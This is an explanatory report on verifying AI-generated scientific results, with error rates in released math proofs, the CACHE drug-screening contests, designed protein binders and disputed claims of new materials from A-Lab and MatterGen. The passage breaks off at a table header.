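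On 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which they describe as normal in frontier mathematics. If all 14 were in papers without Lean code, about 4% of those papers had a known error, serious or not. Xena's post five weeks after the release still put the number of withdrawals at three. That is mildly reassuring, since the most famous problems presumably drew the most readers, but obscure papers may have had no readers. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

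The papers without code may also be worse than average for their subject. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which proofs it tried and failed to formalise, and a failed attempt is some evidence of a gap in the argument. (It may also just mean that Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions.)

Errors can also spread, as the sign error did. One paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The model's answer is no, but its 62-page proof relies on two other new papers from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of holding.

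A theorem can still be true if its proof is withdrawn, and human proofs have gaps too. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Cureton and colleagues found an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is part of the classification, and used a different argument.

For someone who wants to rely on one of the 397 papers, the best next step is probably to have a model formalise it, starting with the results it borrows from other new papers. Estimating the error rate for the whole group would require checking a random sample, as the section on designing a verification programme explains. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly could cause lasting damage. The thousands of unread definitions behind the classification theorem are a good reason to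 take that warning seriously.

### Whether the result is new

A proof checker can't determine whether somebody has already proved a theorem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Paul Erdős's problems and made progress on eleven more. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Lean would have passed all of those proofs if someone had formalised them, so checking whether the results were new required a literature search.

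Correctness doesn't settle questions of academic conduct either. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct in August 2026 over some earlier results. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper.

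### An answer that anyone can check

Some discoveries are easy to check even without a formal proof. ECDSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages, relies on elliptic curves, which are equations with particular constants. When the US standards agency NIST adopted ECDSA in 2000, it published a 20-byte "seed" for each of several curves. A scrambling function turns each seed into one of its curve's constants, so nobody could choose that constant directly. But someone could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, which worried some cryptographers.

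The best clue to the seeds' origin was a recollection by Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, that they came from scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried to guess the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had found the seeds came from a program, not a phrase. The program fed the current time, in seconds, into a standard random number generator called drand48 and tried the output 20 bytes at a time until it got a valid curve.

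Valsorda (2026) checked this by writing a separate version of the program, as described in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. This independent validation required no access to Claude's reasoning. The times fall in 1997 and 1998, which contain about 63 million seconds. Even if Claude had tried 1,000 strings for each second, the chance that any would match a given 20-byte seed by coincidence is less than one in 10³⁷.

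The method produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda hasn't found a good explanation for the missing half. This doesn't cast doubt on where the published seeds came from. The evidence that the curves have no deliberate weakness is less direct than the evidence for the seeds' origin. Seeds taken from a clock make a backdoor much less plausible, but in principle someone could have run the program at many different times and kept the output they liked.

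## Testing predicted molecules and sorting real hits from false ones

To test a predicted molecule, someone has to make it and measure what it does, because no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof. The measurement can also be wrong. The best evidence on how often experiments confirm predicted molecules comes from CACHE, a series of contests in which an outside laboratory tests molecules chosen by computational chemists. Teams submitted about 8,800 molecules in the five completed challenges, and the laboratories confirmed fewer than 1% of them. Developers of designed proteins report much higher success rates, and some designed proteins have also done well in blinded tests.

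### How a computer screen works

CACHE stands for Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments. Its first target was part of LRRK2, the protein most often mutated in inherited Parkinson's disease. Li, Ackloo and colleagues (2024), in *CACHE Challenge #1*, describe how 23 teams looked for molecules that bind to it:

1. The library. The teams searched a catalogue of 36 billion molecules that the supplier Enamine offered to make on request.
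2. The ranking. Most teams used docking, but docking billions of molecules is slow, so some docked a sample and trained a neural network to predict the other scores. Others had a model invent molecules and then looked for the nearest match in the catalogue.
3. The purchase. Each team chose up to about 100 molecules, after removing any that were too large, too greasy or too reactive. Enamine managed to make 93% of those ordered from it.
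4. The first assay. An assay is a laboratory test for one property. Here the laboratory fixed the protein to a chip, washed each molecule over it at one or two concentrations, and used reflected light to detect whether anything stuck. This method is called surface plasmon resonance, and K7's sensor test was of this kind.
5. The dose-response test. Molecules that pass go through the assay again at several concentrations. The signal from a real binder rises and then levels off as the binding sites fill up.

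The dose-response test gives the dissociation constant, the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the binding sites. A lower value means tighter binding. Challenge 1 accepted any value below 150 micromolar (µM), a limit that allows very weak binding. Many drugs bind thousands of times more tightly, but chemists can often improve a weak binder once they know the binding is real.

### How an inactive molecule can look active

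| Problem | Why the molecule looks active | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Clumping | Clumps trap the protein or stick to the chip | Shine a laser through the solution and look for scattered light; repeat the assay with more detergent |
| Fluorescence interference | The molecule itself glows or absorbs light | Repeat the measurement without the protein; use an assay that doesn't rely on fluorescence |
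| Impurity | Something else in the vial does the binding | Make a fresh batch and check its purity; test close chemical relatives |
| Non-specific binding | The molecule sticks to proteins in general | Try it on an unrelated protein |
| Binding in the wrong place | The molecule binds, but not where the computer predicted | Determine a crystal structure, or see whether it displaces something known to bind there |

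These problems are common. In challenge 1, 73 molecules had a measurable dissociation constant below the cut-off. Li and colleagues found signs of poor solubility in 37 of them, and 17 also bound to an unrelated protein. One reason is that weak binders give a signal only at high concentrations, where many molecules stop dissolving properly.

Some molecules also distort fluorescence assays by interfering with the light. In challenge 4, CACHE tested 201 relatives of earlier hits in a fluorescence assay, and 45 of them interfered, more strongly at higher doses. CACHE sent those 45 to the chip instead of discarding them, because a molecule that glows may also bind. In challenge 3, CACHE measured each candidate with and without the protein to separate the molecule's own light from the effect of binding.

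A crystal structure can also mislead about where a molecule binds. One molecule in challenge 1 was supposed to sit in the central hole of a doughnut-shaped protein, but in the crystal it sat between two copies of the protein. Li and colleagues then made a mutant protein with the site seen in the crystal blocked. The molecule bound to the mutant just as well, so it probably binds at a different site in solution.

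A molecule that fails one of these checks may still be active. One molecule from challenge 1 clumped, but a close relative dissolved properly and clearly bound in a magnetic resonance test. This test detects a change in the signal from a molecule's fluorine atoms when the molecule attaches to a protein. If the team had thrown out everything that clumped, it would have missed a real family of binders.

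The second test also has to measure something that binding is known to affect. In challenge 2, CACHE planned to confirm binding by checking whether the molecules stopped the target from breaking down ATP, its fuel. The results barely correlated with binding, and CACHE dropped the test as a criterion for hits. Nobody had established that a molecule bound in that groove would stop the reaction, so a negative result was weak evidence against binding.

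### What happened to the molecules in the CACHE challenges

CACHE selects teams by double-blind review and tests every team's molecules in a challenge with the same assays. Teams with a hit then choose up to 50 analogues, close chemical relatives of the hit. If several analogues also bind, an impurity in one vial is unlikely to explain the original result. A committee of industry scientists then scores the evidence.

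| Challenge and target | Tested | Passed the first screen | Passed the dose-response test | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. LRRK2 (Parkinson's disease) | 1,955 | 440 | 73 | 7 |
| 2. NSP13 (coronavirus) | 1,957 | – | 46 | about 14 |
| 3. Nsp3 (coronavirus) | 1,739 | 302 | 166 | 28 |
| 4. CBLB (cancer) | 1,688 | 46 | 11 | 2 |
| 5. MCHR1 (metabolic disorders) | 1,455 | 147 | 44 | 16 |

(A few molecules with unclear signals also went forward, to avoid losing real binders. The 14 in challenge 2 is the 0.7% given in *CACHE Challenge #2* (2025), converted to a count.)

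The next table gives the survival rates. "Confirmed" has a different meaning in each challenge, so the standard is in the last column.

| Challenge | Confirmed, of those tested | Of those passing the first screen | Of those passing the dose-response test | Standard of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 10% | Analogues bind, and a second kind of assay agrees |
| 2 | 0.7% | – | 30% | Binding on the chip |
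| 3 | 1.6% | 9% | 17% | Two kinds of assay agree |
| 4 | 0.1% | 4% | 18% | "Clearly confirmed" after several kinds of assay |
| 5 | 1.1% | 11% | 36% | Analogues are active in the same assay |

Most molecules that pass a first screen are false hits, or at least impossible to confirm. In challenge 5, about 1% of the molecules that arrived at the laboratory were eventually confirmed, compared with 11% of those that passed the first screen and 36% of those that also passed the dose-response test. Someone who receives a list of "hits" from a computer screen should therefore ask which of these stages the molecules have reached.

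The challenges are not strictly comparable, mainly because their standards of confirmation differed. Challenge 5 seems to have gone much better than challenge 1, but its 16 successes needed only active analogues. In challenge 1, the teams followed up 42 of the 73 initial hits. By Li and colleagues' counts for each hit, 19 of the 42 (45%) had at least one analogue that bound below 150 µM, and only seven (17%) also passed a second kind of assay. By the looser standard, challenge 1 would look no worse than challenge 5, although the analogues in challenge 5 had to be active at a much lower concentration, below 10 µM.

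The targets also differed in difficulty. Nobody had reported any molecule that bound to the LRRK2 site, and the teams had only a structure of the empty protein. The target in challenge 5 had more than 3,000 known binders by CACHE's count, but no experimental structure. The target in challenge 4 had more than 800 known binders, yet that challenge had the lowest rate, perhaps because the target changes shape. The assays and concentrations also differed. Chance matters too with numbers this small, since two successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 48%.

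Some of the unconfirmed molecules must be real binders. The magnetic resonance test in challenge 1 worked only for molecules containing fluorine, so a good binder without fluorine could go unconfirmed. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate team soaked all 1,739 molecules into crystals of the protein and got structures for 44. Half of these had not shown clear binding in the ordinary assays, probably because they bound too weakly. The confirmed rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of molecules that bind at all, though a molecule that binds too weakly to measure is seldom useful.

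A sixth CACHE challenge is under way, and its published first round found 29 hits among 1,344 molecules. CACHE has high confidence in just one hit, the only one that passed all three kinds of assay, medium confidence in 21 and low confidence in seven. The analogues were still in testing in August 2026, according to *CACHE Challenge #5 reveals multiple paths to success against a hard-to-target GPCR* (2026), an announcement by Conscience, the Canadian non-profit that runs the contests.

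### Real binders that are not new

In several challenges, teams were asked to find molecules unlike any known binder, which proved much harder than just finding a binder. In challenge 3, more than 85% of the submitted molecules were chemically new, but 27 of the 28 confirmed binders contained the same ring structure as earlier binders, one that mimics part of the protein's natural partner. One team had 11 hits from 92 molecules, by far the most, and the committee judged none of them new. A team can evidently raise its survival rate by submitting molecules similar to known binders.

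The most novel hit from challenge 3 is still in doubt. When the laboratory tested a fresh batch, it reproduced the fluorescence result but not the binding on the chip, according to CACHE. The team's follow-up molecules weren't chemically similar enough to the hit to show whether it was real.

Good evidence supports another hit from the same challenge. *Structure-based discovery of inhibitors of Mac1 domain of nonstructural protein-3 of SARS-CoV-2*, by the team that found the hit, reports that all 17 of the molecule's close analogues displaced the natural partner and that 12 of them also bound on the chip. A crystal structure confirmed the predicted position. The committee considered the molecule only moderately new because it kept the familiar ring and added an unusual group.

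The contests don't show a clear advantage for machine learning. Two of the seven best methods in challenge 1 relied on decades-old techniques, and four of the seven best in challenge 3 used only physics-based calculations. Players of an online puzzle game also supplied six of the hits in challenge 3. However, CACHE launched its first five challenges between January 2022 and December 2023, so these are base rates for the tools of that period. The results of challenges 7 and 8, which are not yet out, should be a better guide to current tools.

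### Why published screens report higher rates

Most published computer screens report far better results than CACHE. *A Comprehensive Survey of Prospective Structure-Based Virtual Screening for Early Drug Discovery* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) collected 419 docking studies and listed 16 that had each searched at least ten million molecules. In those 16, between 3% and 39% of the tested molecules were active, with a median of about 16%. An older review, *Pharmacophore Models and Pharmacophore-Based Virtual Screening* (Kaserer, Beck and colleagues, 2015), gives a typical range of 5% to 40% for pharmacophore-based screens, along with rates for testing molecules at random.

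In 2024, the company Atomwise published a study of 318 targets, for which its neural network chose the molecules to test. Most of the projects were collaborations with academic laboratories that ran their own assays. On average, about 7% of the molecules were active.

| Kind of screen | Share of tested molecules that were active |
|---|---|
| Random selection, three targets | 0.02%, 0.08% and 0.55% |
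| Sixteen large published docking screens | 3% to 39% |
| Atomwise, 318 targets | about 7% on average |
| CACHE, after the dose-response test | 0.7% to 10% |
| CACHE, confirmed | 0.1% to 1.6% |

Much of the gap comes from counting hits at different stages. Published hit rates usually resemble CACHE's rates after the dose-response test, which are several times higher than its confirmed rates.

The computational screens seem to beat random selection, but it is hard to tell by how much. Random screens often test molecules at around 10 µM, whereas CACHE counted much weaker binders as hits in most challenges, which raises its hit rate. A fair comparison would test randomly chosen molecules in the same assay.

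Easier targets are another reason for the high published rates. More than half of the studies that Zhu and colleagues collected were on proteins with over 100 known binders, and only 22% were on proteins with fewer than ten. Andrianov, Haroldsen and Karanicolas (2024), in *vScreenML v2.0*, found rates of 14% to 63% for one family of cell-surface receptors and 3% to 12% for other proteins. Chemists know that binders for many of those receptors need a particular nitrogen-containing group, and they tend to reject candidates without one, so their knowledge explains part of the high rates. CACHE's organisers deliberately choose difficult targets, so its rates may underestimate what a company working on a familiar protein would achieve.

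Loose thresholds also raise hit rates. One published screen against the target of challenge 3 found 13 active molecules out of 124 (10%), compared with 1.6% in the contest. But the weakest of the 13 reached half of its effect only at 504 µM, while CACHE's chip test generally required a dissociation constant below 100 µM.

Reviewers can report different numbers of active molecules from the same experiment, presumably because they define "active" differently. For a screen against the alpha-2A adrenergic receptor, Andrianov and colleagues count 30 active molecules out of 48 (63%), while Zhu and colleagues count 17 (35%). For KEAP1, a protein involved in the cell's response to stress, they count 69 and 23 out of 590, respectively.

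Selective reporting probably explains some of the rest. Zhu and colleagues included only studies that had measured the strength of their hits, which would exclude any screen that found none. CACHE also publishes failures, and 12 of the 23 teams in challenge 3 had no hits.

A team can also describe its contest results more favourably than the organisers do. *Targeting the RNA-Binding Site of SARS-CoV-2 NSP13 by FRASE-bot* (Wang, Mettu and colleagues, 2026) reports four "confirmed binders" from the first round of CACHE challenge 2. The committee gave the team's best molecule 13.3 points, and CACHE described only the five molecules with more than 15 points as the more promising ones. Both accounts can be accurate, because a molecule can bind and still be a poor starting point for a drug.

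### Designed proteins and antibodies

Some drugs are proteins, and computers can now design small proteins meant to stick to a chosen target. A laboratory can make almost any short protein from its sequence, so the designer isn't limited to a catalogue. Developers report much higher hit rates for these designs. NVIDIA, for example, reports 63.5% for its Proteina-Complexa model on one target.

In the best-documented recent test, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two of Anthropic's Claude models received a 16,000-word guide to protein design, a computing budget and a list of targets. The models chose a binding site on each target, ran open-source design programs and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two contract laboratories made the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%)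 bound their targets. Among the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound, so its ranking helped predict which designs would bind.

This result is fairly trustworthy. The study reports every design, including the failures, and the laboratories measured binding at concentrations up to 1 µM, a far stricter test than CACHE's. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories, classed 336 designs (25%) as binders based on its own data. The total leaves out 120 designs for a target that clumped and gave no usable readings. Even if all 120 had failed, the rate would still be about 25%.

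But Shanehsazzadeh works for Anthropic, which chose the targets, and people had already designed binders for many of them. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* notes that Claude had access to the entries in four of the six contests used for comparison, though it was told not to start from existing binders. The rates also varied widely by target. Adaptyv Bio reports a rate of 80% for TREM2, an immune receptor, while none of the designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound. The 27% average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular new target.

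Open competitions are a useful comparison because many people enter and an outside laboratory tests the designs:

| Test | Designs tested | Successes | Rate | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% | Binds |
| Claude, RBX1 only | 90 | 28 | 31% | Binds |
| Open competition, RBX1 | 245 | 9 | 3.7% | Binds |
| Bits to Binders, CD20 | 12,000 | 707 | 5.9% | Makes engineered immune cells multiply |
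| Adaptyv Bio competition, EGFR | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | Binds more tightly than an approved antibody |

The RBX1 rows are the closest to a like-for-like comparison. The intervals are 22% to 41% for Claude and 2% to 7% for the competition, so chance can't explain the difference. Claude's tightest binder had a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar (thousandths of a µM), compared with 45 for the competition's winner on the same plate. The winner measured 25.7 in the original competition, so repeat measurements can differ by nearly a factor of two, but that is much less than the gap between the two designs. The comparison can't separate Claude's skill from its head start, because Claude had a reading list of earlier competition reports and the contestants varied in experience. The gap was proportionally smaller on TREM2, at 80% against 38%, and Claude's best design didn't beat the winner of the Nipah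 virus competition.

The other two competitions used stricter standards. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, by Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, describes Bits to Binders, in which each design became the part of an immune cell that recognises cancer and had to make the cell multiply in response to its target. The teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%, so a developer who published only the best team's rate could have reported more than six times the overall rate. For the EGFR competition, Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity* reports 1,131 submissions, of which Adaptyv Bio tested 400. The two successes bound more tightly than cetuximab, a cancer drug, and other designs may have bound EGFR less tightly.

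Non-specific binding is a problem for proteins too. Manifold Bio tested a million Proteina-Complexa designs against 127 targets at once and found specific binders for 68% of the targets. NVIDIA's own summary gives hits on the intended target for 115 of the 127 (91%), along with off-target hits for all of them. Most of the difference is presumably because the 68% counts only specific binders. Both figures are rates per target, with an average of almost 8,000 designs for each target, so they can't be compared with Claude's 27% per design.

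Antibodies are harder to design than these small proteins because they bind their targets with flexible loops whose shape is difficult to predict. In 2025, Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound their targets, and that at least one design worked for half of the 52 targets it tried. These are the developer's own figures, and they are harder to judge than the RBX1 result, which came from an open competition.

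### Halicin, an antibiotic lead

For an antibiotic, the first assay can measure something closer to the final purpose, which is to stop bacteria from growing. The best-known example is halicin, from *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). Stokes, Yang and colleagues tested 2,335 molecules on *E. coli* and trained a neural network on the results. They then used the network to rank about 6,100 existing drugs and drug candidates, and tested 99 of the highest-ranked ones. Of these, 51 (52%) stopped the bacteria from growing.

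The team also tested 63 of the lowest-ranked molecules, and only two worked. Most screens lack this kind of control, and the result is strong evidence that the network had learned something useful. But the 52% is a first-assay rate on a library of drug-like molecules that included known antibacterials, so it shouldn't be compared with CACHE's confirmed rates. The team then tested 23 molecules from a library of 107 million, and eight were active against at least one species of bacteria.

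Halicin stood out among the 51 because its structure was unlike that of standard antibiotics. Researchers had previously investigated it as a treatment for diabetes. It killed several drug-resistant species in the laboratory and treated two kinds of infection in mice. By 2025, five years after the announcement, it had not entered a clinical trial.

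## Making predicted materials and identifying what formed

Chemists who try to make a predicted crystal can misidentify what they made. In 2023, the robotic laboratory A-Lab reported 41 new materials from 58 attempts, but outside chemists who reviewed the data concluded that none were new. In a stricter test in November 2026, physicists tried to make 34 predicted compounds, and three (9%) were new and formed a predicted structure.

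### How computers predict stability

A compound is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other substances. Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy 100 meV per atom below that of the separate elements (an meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt), and someone predicts a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, a mixture with an energy 50 meV per atom below that of the elements. If a calculation puts A₃B at 60 meV per atom below the elements, its energy is 10 meV per atom lower than the mixture's, so it should be stable. If the calculation puts it only 40 meV below, it should tend to break up into A and AB.

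Chemists plot the energy of every known compound against its composition and join the lowest points to form a boundary called the convex hull. A compound on the hull should be stable, and one above it should decompose, although many slightly above it exist.

The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the quantum mechanics of the electrons in a solid. Three public databases, the Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria, each list around 100,000 compounds that DFT predicts to be stable.

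DFT is too slow to run on billions of candidates, so researchers use machine learning mainly to choose which ones to calculate. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) did this with GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*. They swapped elements in known crystals to create more than a billion candidates and used a neural network trained on DFT results to estimate their energies. They then ran DFT on the promising ones and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of candidates selected with the network that were also stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80%.

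That 80% measures agreement between a fast calculation and a slow one. Where DFT is wrong about a compound, a network trained on DFT will probably be wrong too. Merchant and colleagues recalculated energies with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the two- and three-element compounds still came out as stable. This is a better check, but it is still a calculation rather than an experiment.

### Why a low energy is not enough

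The hull's reliability depends on the list of competing compounds. GNoME's predictions pushed at least 5,000 supposedly stable materials off the hulls of older databases, and later discoveries could push GNoME's own materials off the hull too.

The computed energies can also be wrong. A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and kept getting LaMnO₃, which DFT places 120 meV per atom above the hull even though chemists have often made it. The databases sometimes disagree too. Of the 34 compounds in the 2026 test, 31 were in more than one database, and 14 of those were below the hull in one and above it in another.

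Even a correct energy applies only at absolute zero, but chemists often make these materials at around 1,000°C, where entropy favours more disordered arrangements. Many reactions between solid powders are also very slow, so the atoms may not reach the predicted arrangement. Nor does distance from the hull identify which structures form in practice. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues note that the Materials Project lists 21 structures of silica (SiO₂) within 10 meV of the hull, and that cristobalite, one of silica's most common forms, isn't among them.

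### How X-ray diffraction identifies a crystal

When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, its evenly spaced layers of atoms reflect them strongly at certain angles. A detector records each strong reflection as a peak. The peaks' angles depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. To identify the powder, chemists use Rietveld refinement, in which a program adjusts a model of the crystal until the pattern calculated from the model matches the measured one.

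Identification is difficult because different crystals can have almost the same pattern. In table salt, for example, potassium can randomly replace any fraction of the sodium without changing the basic structure. This is compositional disorder, in which two or more elements share the same position in the crystal. About half of the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of known crystals, have this kind of disorder. Standard DFT can't easily represent a position that is half sodium and half potassium, so the prediction databases give each element its own positions. An ordered version of a known disordered material can therefore appear in these databases as a new compound.

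When different metals in a crystal occupy separate positions, the repeating unit is usually larger or less symmetrical than when they are mixed at random, which can add peaks to the diffraction pattern. A-Lab reported making Mg₃NiO₄ with magnesium and nickel in separate positions. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that this ordered crystal should have a peak near 21°, and A-Lab's pattern has none there. The size of the repeating unit also fits a crystal with the two metals mixed at random, a kind of material chemists have studied for years. The unit measures 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, so a random mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should measure about 4.203 Å, which is what A-Lab found.

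If the two elements have nearly the same number of electrons, as tin and antimony do, the extra peaks are too weak to see. Leeman and colleagues argue that a chemist should then assume they have made the known, disordered material unless another method shows otherwise. Neutron diffraction, for instance, can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. The distinction matters because ordered and disordered forms of a material can have quite different magnetic and electrical properties.

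### The A-Lab's 41 materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The team chose targets that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning absent from the ICSD, and that lay on the hull or within 10 meV of it. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took X-ray patterns, which software used to identify what had formed. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another algorithm planned a new attempt. After 17 days the team reported 41 "novel" compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

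Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon publicly criticised the X-ray analysis. According to Chemistry World (2024), Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly do a better refinement, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

Palgrave then joined Leeman and others in a full reanalysis. It covered 43 materials, because A-Lab's team had made two more with human help. Of these, A-Lab had classed 36 as full successes, and Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35 of them. Many had more than one:

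| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The model fits the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis isn't the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

For one compound, the peak that would have revealed the ordering lies at 9.3°, but A-Lab's measurements started at 10°. Five other compounds were lead antimony oxides that chemists had reported in disordered form in the 1980s.

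Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, but other chemists had published all three between 2021 and 2023, so A-Lab had made no new materials. Leeman's team had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs and didn't claim their own fits were definitive.

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues clarified that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive, so the result is now 36 out of 57, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds as in Leeman and colleagues' table.)

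The A-Lab team has a reasonable defence. They count a partly disordered version of the target as a success because the databases contain only ordered structures. Earlier reports of the same or similar compounds exist for many of the targets, but those reports weren't in the recipe-planning models' training data, so A-Lab had to work out how to make each one. The team also says that for all 36 compounds, they could fit the X-ray data satisfactorily only by including the target. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis before *Nature* published the correction.

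A-Lab's 63% success rate is respectable for a test of automated chemistry, although only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. The 63% measures how often A-Lab could make something with roughly the requested composition and structure. Few if any of those products were new to science, so the figure shouldn't be used as a survival rate for new materials.

A quick database search could have raised doubts earlier. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automated comparison of crystal shapes that took seconds to find close matches in the ICSD for all 43 materials. A close match doesn't prove that two materials are the same, but a chemist can use it to see which known compound to rule out.

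### The dispute over TaCr₂O₆

A similar dispute arose over MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures directly. In January 2025 its developers reported that they had made one of the materials it predicted, TaCr₂O₆, though in a disordered form. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the material is essentially a tantalum chromium oxide reported in 1971. The older compound was in the reference data that the developers used to check for novelty.

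The developers reported one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, while the 1971 compound has equal numbers. Juelsholt refitted the developers' X-ray data and found that tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, which is closer to the old compound (50%) than to the predicted one (33%). The original fit had assumed that the atoms don't vibrate at all, which is impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt's figure could also be off, because the developers hadn't fully described their instrument.

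Nobody had reported the exact predicted composition before, so whether it counts as new depends on the definition. Tantalum and chromium can mix in a wide range of proportions in this structure, so a model could generate an endless series of compounds by changing the ratio slightly. Juelsholt would count a new ratio as a real advance if it had better properties. This one doesn't seem better, since the developers measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the 1971 compound.

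### A test of 34 predictions

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, counting a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 three-element compounds on or near the hulls of the Materials Project, OQMD and Alexandria, and made them by melting the elements together with an electric arc under argon (arc melting). They held some samples at 1,000°C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into order.

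| What formed | Targets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted structure, new compound | 3 | GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si, ZrPt₅Si |
| A predicted structure, but known or closely related to a known compound | 3 | YSnCu, ScCrC₂, YAl₃Cu₂ |
| A different ordered structure | 2 | YCoSi₃, YCoSi |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 | Hf₂MoIr |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 | ScPd₂Au |
| Several separate substances | 11 | GdFeGe₃ |
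| Not identified | 4 | La₂PdAu₂ |

The three successes give a survival rate of 9%, with an interval from 3% to 23%. YCoSi₃ was a partial success. A 1974 paper had listed its composition without a structure, and Di Gianluca and colleagues found the first structure, but it wasn't the one the databases rank as most stable.

Even this standard is slightly lenient, because GdPt₂Ge came from OQMD's list but formed the structure that Alexandria predicts. The standard may also be too strict, because three of the ten compounds classed as disordered could be ordered. For two of these, the answer depends on how iron and cobalt are arranged, and the peaks that would show the arrangement are at most 0.04% as high as the strongest peak.

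A standard similar to A-Lab's would count the ten disordered versions as well as the six compounds with a predicted structure, raising the total from 6 to 16 out of 34, or 47%.

The 9% has two important limits as a base rate. The predictions came from databases built largely on physics calculations, so it may not apply to crystals from newer machine-learning models. Di Gianluca and colleagues also used only one method of synthesis. Arc-melted metal cools quickly, which can freeze disorder in place, and some of the 31 other compounds might form by a slower route. (The week at 1,000°C didn't produce the predicted order in Hf₂MoIr or Sc₃Pd₂Cu.)

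### Rules for choosing better targets

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three properties separated the eight targets that formed an ordered structure from the rest:

1. The compound lies below the hull in OQMD, where the hull includes every other composition of the same elements.
2. The predicted probability of disorder is under 20%. A neural network estimates this from the chemical formula alone.
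3. The structure is dynamically stable, meaning that its atoms return to their places after a small displacement. The team checked this with a machine-learning model of the forces between atoms.

Eight of the 11 targets with all three properties formed, and none of the other 23 did. Applying the rules takes little computation because it requires no new DFT calculations.

The 73% success rate (8 out of 11) is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because the team found the rules by looking at the same 34 results. It also includes compounds that were already known. The team had drawn its targets from three lists, and the results for each list show why this matters:

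| List | Targets | Formed an ordered structure | Entirely new compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no reported compound of the same three elements | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: exactly one reported compound of the three elements | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| C: low predicted disorder | 8 | 5 | 0 |

List C did best at forming ordered compounds, but none of the five was entirely new by the team's standard. A model trained on known compounds tends to favour similar ones, which chemists may well have already made. The numbers are small, but anyone who filters predictions this way should measure novelty separately from whether synthesis succeeds.

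### Why success rates range from 0% to 94%

Di Gianluca and colleagues also review earlier tests, with very different results. Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 predicted compounds, and 15 formed as predicted, all at previously unreported compositions. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15, and none formed. Prein and colleagues reported seven successes out of 16.

| Test | Success rate | What counted as success |
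|---|---|---|
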